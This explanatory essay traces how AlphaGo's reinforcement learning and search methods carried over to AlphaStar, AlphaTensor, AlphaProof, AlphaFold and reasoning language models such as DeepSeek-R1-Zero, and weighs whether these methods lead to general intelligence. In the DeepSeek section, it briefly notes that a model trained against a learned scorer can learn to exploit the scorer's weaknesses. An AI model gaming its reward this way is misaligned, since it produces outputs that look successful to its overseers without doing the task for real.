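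They also used AlphaZero as an example, since it learned openings, tactics and long-term strategy from a reward for only the result of the game. If they are right, programs like AlphaZero are narrow because their worlds are narrow, and a similar learner in a rich world would become general.

One objection is that this is hard to test. If a program fails to become general, its makers can always say that the learner was too weak or its world too simple. Silver and his co-authors did not say how much experience an agent would need, which matters when each attempt is slow or dangerous. Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number cannot properly represent several conflicting goals. A designer can combine the goals into one number, but must then decide in advance how much of one goal to give up for another.

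The squirrel is also a weaker example than it seems, because it does not start from random settings. Evolution gave it eyes, instincts and a liking for nuts before it had earned any reward. Marcus would call most of this innate. Evolution can be described as a kind of reward maximisation too, but then "enough" includes hundreds of millions of years of trial and error by earlier animals.

For someone building a system, the most serious difficulty is probably the one Langford raised, that an agent that never happens to find a reward has nothing to maximise. DeepMind had already run into this problem with StarCraft.

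### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Players see enemy units only when their own units are nearby, so they have to guess what the opponent is preparing. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, the program DeepMind built to play the game in 2019.

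Like AlphaZero, AlphaStar used reinforcement learning from wins and losses, with neural networks to choose actions and estimate who would win. It did not use tree search to look ahead move by move, which would have been very hard with about 10^26 possible actions at each step and an opponent it mostly could not see.

For AlphaStar, the researchers went back to using human games in training. It first learned to imitate recorded matches, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players. During reinforcement learning, the researchers sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player had put up buildings. They also penalised it for moving too far from the choices the imitating network would have made.

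Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of aircraft. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. The first time it builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, so reinforcement learning will teach it to stop building them. It would need thousands of correct steps in a row to discover that aircraft are useful. Human players already knew this, and training on their games kept such strategies in AlphaStar's repertoire.

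In a shorter StarCraft experiment on one map, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while a version without any human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent. More training might have narrowed the gap, but Go programs needed no human data to get started.

Pure self-play has another weakness in StarCraft, because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that only plays its latest version can keep switching between these strategies without improving. The researchers therefore trained a league of programs. The main programs played a wide range of current and past opponents, with more games against those that beat them. Others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole. Wang and colleagues later attacked KataGo in much the same way, but DeepMind made the attacks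 part of the training. Almost 900 versions took part over 44 days.

During training, the network that estimated AlphaStar's chance of winning could see both sides of the game, including information that was hidden during play. This gave AlphaStar a more reliable signal to learn from. In a test against fixed opponents, the program won 82% of its games after training with this extra information and 22% after training without it. DeepMind's researchers had given this network alone the full view of the game that both players have in Go.

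The final version reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three of the game's playable races, and ranked above 99.8% of human players. A professional player approved the limits on how fast it could act. Its opponents did not know who they were facing and could not study it over many games, so the result does not show how well it would have done against people looking for its weaknesses. Google DeepMind (2019) expected the same methods to apply to many other domains, but for StarCraft, at least, the methods needed many human examples.

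### AlphaTensor

DeepMind's next problem, matrix multiplication, was in some ways more like Go than StarCraft was. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example whenever they run a neural network. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Using his method on large matrices, block by block, saves a lot of work.

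Mathematicians already knew how to turn the search for such methods into a puzzle. Multiplying two matrices of a given size corresponds to a fixed three-dimensional block of numbers, called a tensor. Every way of writing the tensor as a sum of simple pieces gives a correct multiplication method that uses one multiplication per piece. There are so many possible sums that nobody knows the best method even for 3 × 3 matrices. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022) describes how DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for these sums.

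DeepMind turned the puzzle into a single-player game. The game starts with the tensor, each move subtracts one piece, and the player finishes when only zeros are left. The player loses a point for each move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best. The program has full information about the game, and simple arithmetic shows whether a solution is correct.

AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's combination of a network and a tree search, and it learned from its own games. The search considered only a sample of moves, because there were too many to list. It is easy to make a puzzle by starting from its solution, so to help with exploration, the researchers added random pieces together to get tensors whose solutions they already knew. They trained AlphaTensor on these as well as on its own attempts. This gave it examples to copy, but the solutions in them were randomly generated, not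 devised by people.

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47, in arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1. This was a new mathematical result, and the program had not been given the known methods. But people had already turned the problem into a puzzle, and the program could solve only puzzles of that type.

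### AlphaProof and proofs as moves

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it in July 2024, after it had solved problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

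AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A proof in Lean can consist of a series of commands, called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved, as a move in Go changes the board. Lean rejects commands that break the rules of logic, and it checks the whole proof at the end.

One example in the paper is proving that there is a prime larger than some number n. A good first command is to define p as the smallest factor, other than 1, of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. We then need to show that p is prime and larger than n. If p were n or smaller, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would also divide their difference, 1, which is impossible. This argument is easy to check, but it is hard to think of using n! + 1, which the theorem does not mention.

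AlphaProof's network reads the current state of the proof, suggests commands and estimates how many more the proof will need. The search then chooses what to explore with nearly the same formula as AlphaGo Zero. Each command costs one point, which favours short proofs. Q, the part of the formula that favours promising options, becomes

Q = γ^(n − 1)

where n is now the estimated number of commands left and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a proof that needs one more command has a Q of 1, one that needs three has 0.81, and one that needs seven has 0.53.

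DeepMind had to change how the search handles steps that split a proof into parts, as in the example, where p must be both prime and larger than n, because a proof needs all its parts, while a Go player needs only one good move. At these steps, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, so it favors the part that looks hardest. If one part needs three more commands and the other seven, their values are 0.19 and 0.47, and the search will tend to work on the longer part first. This saves effort, because proving the easy part is useless if the hard one is impossible.

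AlphaProof has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a command. It keeps extending one search tree until it finds a proof or disproof or runs out of time. It learns only from successful attempts, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn from the loser's moves as well as the winner's.

### Where the problems came from

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero endless practice from a single starting position, the empty board. A program that learns mathematics needs many different problems, and people had written very few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 by hand to get it started. The model eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each.

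The translations were often wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt succeeded 60% of the time. A wrong translation could still be useful for training, because AlphaProof could learn from trying to prove or disprove a statement that differed from the original problem.

Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. For AlphaProof, DeepMind instead used a program called a matchmaker to choose the problems. The matchmaker favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts over those that AlphaProof always solved or consistently failed to solve. It also allowed more search after failures.

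AlphaProof could not have learned to prove theorems starting from random settings, because random text almost never forms a valid proof. Its network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of computer code and mathematical text. It then learned from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library. Even during reinforcement learning, a tenth of its training examples came from those human proofs. AlphaProof could also use the theorems in Mathlib, and DeepMind's researchers added about 100 elementary ones.

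AlphaProof is therefore closer to the 2016 AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero in where its knowledge came from. But it also learned a lot from its own attempts. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, a level its earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

### Practising for a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to learn after it receives the question. Gemini writes variations of the problem, guided by 791 examples. Some are simpler or more general, some are intermediate results that might help, and some apply the same idea elsewhere. A separate program creates more variations by systematically changing the assumptions or the goal. Promising variations are then used to produce new ones, for up to 15 rounds, which yields hundreds of thousands in total. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these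 and on the original problem until it solves the original or runs out of time.

The variations give AlphaProof a lot of practice on one task, as playing one kind of game did for AlphaZero. People often try an easier version of a hard problem too, but they don't need hundreds of thousands of versions. The table shows how the share of problems solved rose with the computing power used on each. The Putnam is a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The Olympiad column leaves out geometry.

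| Average computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Past Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variations | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variations | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A TPU-day is one day's work by one chip. The last row has 360,000 times as much computing as the first, and it less than doubled the share of Olympiad problems solved. These figures exclude the training that all the versions shared, which took about 80,000 TPU-days, and the translation of the problems, which took another 100,000.

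### The 2024 Olympiad

The contest has six problems. DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's general training before the problems were released, and experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Two independent judges, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, gave every solution full marks. Together, the two programs scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver medal score one point short of gold.

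AlphaProof needed two to three days of practice on variations for each of the three problems it solved. Human contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. When a problem asks for an answer, such as all the functions that meet some condition, they also have to find it themselves. For AlphaProof, Gemini suggested 500 possible answers to each such problem. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers for one of the problems it went on to solve and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

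The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were both in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things. One was so hard to express in Lean that the experts had not managed it after a day. On past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% in combinatorics even after practising on variations, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. The translator had also done worst in combinatorics, so the practice problems in that field may have been poorer, but combinatorics could also be harder for this kind of search.

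AlphaProof shows that the method can work well outside games, but that a lot of the work goes into making the new problem resemble a game. Lean supplied exact rules and a clear result, and DeepMind's translator and the variations supplied practice problems. Once these tools existed, other groups could build on them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two later systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean. Another system, Aristotle, still uses Monte Carlo tree search and reached the gold medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad.

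Several of these systems have gone beyond contests. Aristotle and AxiomProver have both produced Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2025, Hubert and colleagues considered research a large step beyond contests, because contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians also invent new ones. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it doesn't provide a reward for interesting definitions.

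### AlphaFold and other systems credited to AlphaGo

Hassabis also credits AlphaGo with preparing the way for AlphaFold, the program that earned him and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he compares this problem to Go. An average protein could fold in about 10^300 ways, even more than the number of positions in Go, so in both cases a program has to learn which possibilities are plausible.

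The comparison describes the difficulty fairly, but the two programs deal with it differently. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures biologists worked out over thirty to forty years with very expensive equipment. Unlike AlphaGo, it did not play against itself or search a tree of moves. Its training was closer to the first stage of AlphaGo's, which used human games, except that the answers came from measurements of nature.

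This is the test that Yudkowsky had invited. AlphaZero could discard human chess knowledge because it could rebuild that knowledge from the rules of chess. AlphaFold could not have replaced the biologists' measurements in the same way, since it had no accurate simulator of proteins that was fast enough to practise on. Hassabis says the data were "just about enough". So a lack of facts about the world can hold AI back, much as Hanson's side of the argument would suggest. But once the facts were available, AlphaFold was not held back for long. It predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins in a year.

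AlphaGo probably helped AlphaFold in other ways. It gave DeepMind experience with large neural networks, and Hassabis writes that he knew the technology was ready for science the moment his team won in Seoul. But AlphaFold's success is not evidence that self-play and tree search work on proteins.

Among Hassabis's other examples, AlphaEvolve is closer to AlphaGo because it also searches a huge space, that of possible computer programs, for algorithms that score well. Google's AI co-scientist, which has several agents debate scientific hypotheses, is further away. A debate has no clear winner as a game of Go does, and an agent can win one with a false hypothesis. In the case Hassabis describes, the co-scientist arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. The evidence for it came from their experiments.

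Hassabis thinks a problem suits present methods if it has a huge number of possible combinations, a clear objective to maximise or minimise, and either enough data or a simulator that can generate more. These criteria are looser than the list of properties that make Go convenient. They accept data in place of a simulator, so AlphaFold qualifies, and they don't require all information to be visible, so StarCraft does too. Someone must still specify exactly what counts as success. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, and nobody has yet found a way to score questions automatically.

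## How much do today's general models owe to AlphaGo's method?

AlphaProof first learned to predict code and mathematical text, then improved by trying to prove things. AI companies now train general models, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, in much the same order. These models can translate, write programs and do mathematics. Hassabis has a strong case for calling AlphaGo a step towards general intelligence if this range comes mostly from AlphaGo's method, and a weaker one if it comes from somewhere else.

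### Two stages of training

The first stage is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text. A network that has to continue both a French novel and a chemistry textbook must pick up some French and some chemistry. Researchers call the result a base model. The 2016 version of AlphaGo started similarly, by learning to predict the moves of strong amateurs, but its examples covered only Go.

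The second stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model answers a mathematics problem or writes code, and the program compares the answer with the known solution or tests the code. Training then makes successful answers more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method doesn't need the human feedback that an earlier one relied on. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method has become the dominant way to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

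### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the second stage unusually clearly. DeepSeek pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. After pretraining, developers usually give a model worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek's researchers skipped this step for the version called R1-Zero because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

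At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. An answer earned one reward for a correct result and another for putting the working and the result in the right places. The reward did not depend on whether the working made sense. The researchers then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that the only reward is for correctness, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

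Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run, so the amount of practice was similar.

DeepSeek tracked the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. It rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's score. When the model answered each problem 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. The 77.9% figure comes from the current version of DeepSeek's paper; *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0%.

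The answers also grew longer during training, often to thousands of tokens. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using "wait" much more often. Nobody had programmed it to do this. It also mixed English and Chinese within answers, so for the finished product, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of more readable reasoning. R1 solved about 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, so it had not simply memorised the problems.

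### What R1-Zero shares with AlphaGo Zero

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random settings | A base model pretrained on mostly human text |
| Practice material | Games against itself | Questions with known answers |
| Reward | Win or loss | Correct result and correct format |
| Opponent | Itself | None |
| Tree search | In training and in play | None |
| Standard of comparison | Value network | Other answers to the same question |

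Both programs learn from their own attempts, and a computer can check which attempts succeeded. But R1-Zero's training is closer to a stage of the 2016 AlphaGo's training that DeepMind later dropped, in which self-play refined a network that had learned to imitate people. Both that stage and R1-Zero's training make the steps of an attempt more or less probable based only on the final result.

AlphaGo Zero got more information from each game than R1-Zero gets from each answer. Its search produced improved move probabilities for every position, so the network could learn that a particular move was poor even in a game it won. R1-Zero is scored only on the whole answer. If a correct answer contains a mistake that the model later noticed and fixed, training makes both the mistake and the correction more probable.

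The general technique is also older than AlphaGo. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace it to work from 1992. DeepSeek's researchers say they took a different idea, tree search, from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but they could not get it to work at scale. There are far more ways to continue a text than a game of chess. When they limited the number of continuations, the search could get stuck on poor solutions. They also found it hard to train a value network that could judge an unfinished answer.

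Others have made some progress with search since then. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search during training and treats each block of 256 tokens as one move, so the longest allowed answer, 16,384 tokens, is about 64 moves. Longer blocks gave the search fewer branches and made it less likely to find a correct solution. R1-Zero also searches in a limited sense when it abandons one approach and tries another within the same answer, but no separate procedure keeps statistics on which approaches work.

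Hassabis says the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't say which. He also says the version of Gemini that reached the gold medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad used an approach inspired by AlphaGo. So Google's models may owe more to AlphaGo than DeepSeek's do.

### Why pretraining comes first

Reinforcement learning needs some early successes to build on. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's first Atari program went for months without winning a single point at Pong, and he began to think the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and soon it won games. He concluded that once a system has some success, researchers can usually improve it.

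Pretraining provides that foothold. A base model that solves 15.6% of the problems in a contest already produces some correct answers to reward, whereas a network with random settings would produce gibberish. DeepSeek's early experiments used two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 671 billion in the model behind R1-Zero. The smaller models' answers grew longer but became repetitive, and their results on AIME problems did not improve meaningfully.

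Pretraining also accounts for most of the range of tasks these models can do. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero much better at problems with checkable answers, but the model could already write about history and cookery before that training. DeepSeek's researchers say they could not build a dependable automatic reward for tasks such as writing. If a model scores the answers, rather than fixed rules, the model being trained can learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on examples to imitate and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

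### New ability or better use of old ability?

Yue and colleagues tested whether the second stage teaches a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. They gave both models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows the results for a base model with 7 billion adjustable numbers on hard mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

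| | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the success rate for a single attempt, but it slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, in programming, and in problems with pictures. Given enough attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

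A model could reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems. For most of those it solved, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. They conclude that training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, a small model that imitated a stronger model's solutions became able to solve problems it could not solve before.

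They think pretraining both helps and limits the model. It makes sensible answers likely enough for reinforcement learning to work, but answers that depart far from what the model learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. AlphaGo Zero had no pretraining to limit it. It would also have passed their test easily, since a network with random settings could play 256 games against a professional without winning any.

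DeepMind had seen something similar in 2016. AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained to imitate human players than with the one refined by reinforcement learning, which played better on its own but chose less varied moves.

However, allowing 256 attempts is generous to the base model. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. It would then count as already able to solve the problem, though few people would say that of a student with the same success rate.

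*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model that becomes more reliable at simple steps can also build solutions its base model did not have. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and training raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 60% to 90%. Its chance of getting them all right rises from about one in 4.5 million to about one in 24. In 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly fail every time, while the trained one would almost certainly succeed at least once. Even by Yue's standard this would be a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it already knew.

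A more direct reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would change their result, and their largest model had 32 billion adjustable numbers, about a twentieth as many as R1-Zero. They have good evidence that the second stage often draws out what pretraining supplied, but they haven't shown that it can never do more.

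DeepSeek's own interpretation lies between the two sides. Its researchers say the base model has a lot of unused potential, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring out. They also found that some of the web pages used in pretraining contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have picked up some of its reasoning from those. To test this, they used reinforcement learning to train a small mathematics model released before the first reasoning models. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version trained in the ordinary way. So reinforcement learning can produce a large improvement without such examples.

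### A model that sets its own problems

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero needed a large supply of questions with known answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this difference by having one model both set and solve the problems. Several of these researchers had also worked on the study by Yue and colleagues.

Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the output that the program gives. A program might sort a list and drop its first item, so that the input 3, 1, 2 gives the output 2, 3. The model practises three kinds of task:

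- predicting the output from the program and the input
- finding an input that would give a certain output
- writing the program from examples of inputs and outputs

A computer runs the code to check that each problem is valid and each answer correct.

The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. It tries each new problem several times, and if it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus its success rate. With eight attempts, a problem it solves once earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to problems the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours problems of moderate difficulty. This reward takes the place of AlphaGo Zero's opponent, which became harder to beat as the program improved.

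Training on these coding problems also raised a general base model's average mathematics score by 10.9 percentage points, and that of a model specialised in code by 15.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning on expert-written coding problems had raised mathematics scores by only 0.65 points on average. This is some evidence for continuity because practice at one kind of task carried over to another, whereas AlphaZero's practice at chess did not improve its Go.

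Zhao and colleagues compare their method with AlphaZero and describe it as using no external data, but this applies only to the second stage of training. Their base models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and this affected the results. The code model started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The model chooses its own problems, but only within three kinds of task that people chose, and people also wrote the programming language that checks the answers.

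### Human writers instead of programmers

A language model draws less on its programmers' knowledge than on that of the millions of people whose writing it learned from. Many of the web pages R1-Zero learned from explained algebra, although DeepSeek's engineers did not. The best test of whether such a model can go beyond its sources is whether it produces a result that none of those writers had.

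In August 2026, Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents worked for eleven days, largely on their own, and that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The work was enormous, but the main ideas were available because mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s. The same summer, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but along the way it found a smaller new result, which Anthropic described as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

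Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis itself. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited Claude with solving it. Alpöge himself said he had found the proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and moving on to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

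No writer in Claude's training data knew this proof, so Claude and Alpöge created new knowledge. They built it out of concepts that other people had developed, as human mathematicians also do. Proofs in Lean provide an ideal checkable reward, and such rewards may well have made Claude better at finding them. But we cannot tell from the finished proof how much Claude owed to each stage of training, so it does not settle the argument about the second stage. Nobody could realistically repeat Yue's test by asking a base model for 256 attempts at a proof of this size.

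The proof is about 17 million lines of code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero, mathematicians now have a reliable result but still have to work out the ideas behind it. Hundreds of people attended a talk by the mathematician Jack Thorne at Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

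### General models at chess

General models can be weak at AlphaZero's own games. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, held a chess tournament for them in August 2025 to open its Game Arena. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4, but the players made elementary blunders, and one model was knocked out because it kept suggesting illegal moves. Today's models are much stronger in general, so the results are weak evidence of how well they play now. But they show that a model could be far more general than AlphaZero and still play chess far worse, even after training on a lot of writing about chess.

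### What Hassabis expects now

Hassabis believes AGI will combine Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold. A world model predicts how the physical world behaves, so a system can use it to consider the results of an action before taking it. MuZero did this on a small scale by learning a model of a game and searching within it.

At Davos in early 2026, Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that large general models would certainly be a key component of AGI, but that one or two more breakthroughs were probably necessary. He wants models that keep learning after their training ends. AlphaZero's kind of learning worked for this in games, but he said nobody had yet worked out how to combine it with large models. He put AGI five to ten years away.

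One of his tests for AGI is whether a system can invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than find a new strategy for it. Another, which he described to Manyika, is to train a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would want several such achievements. He would also want consistency, because a model that can solve Olympiad problems may still get elementary mathematics wrong when someone rephrases the question.

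The 1910 test addresses the question of source well, because the system could not have read the answer. It would be hard to run, since far less text survives from before 1910 than current models learn from, and a failure might only show that the system had too little to read. Both tests also require something hardly any human has done. Hassabis accepts this because he defines AGI as having all the abilities of the human mind, including those of people like Einstein. By that definition, a system could do most people's jobs and still not be AGI.

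### Silver and Sutton's bet on experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that learning from people cannot take a system far beyond what people know, and that future systems should rely much less on human text and learn mainly by acting in the world and observing the results. They point out that a system trained on human thought from a thousand years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. To find a better theory, either system would have had to test its ideas against the world. Yue and colleagues similarly suggest, based on their experiments, that models need longer interaction with an environment to get past the limits of pretraining.

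Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company that is trying to build AI that learns without human data. The best evidence for this approach is AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger than a program that had started from human games. AlphaStar is evidence against it, because the version that learned StarCraft without human data could not beat even a very easy computer opponent. The real world is more like StarCraft than Go, since much of it is hidden and success can require a long series of correct actions. Silver's company will therefore need another way to give its systems the early successes that other companies' systems get from pretraining.

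### The critics' current position

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he disagrees with LeCun, who considers large language models a dead end. Marcus also doubts that these models will lead to general intelligence by themselves, and he sees their recent progress as support for hybrid systems. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that the best models had improved partly because they could run code, a kind of symbolic tool he has long recommended.

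The Riemann proof fits this argument fairly well. Mathematicians trust it because Lean, a program whose logical rules people wrote, checked every line. But Lean did not find the proof. It served the same purpose as the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero's training, which determined who had won without suggesting good moves. Marcus is right that the strongest results so far combine learning with built-in structure, but most of that structure is used to check ideas rather than supply them.
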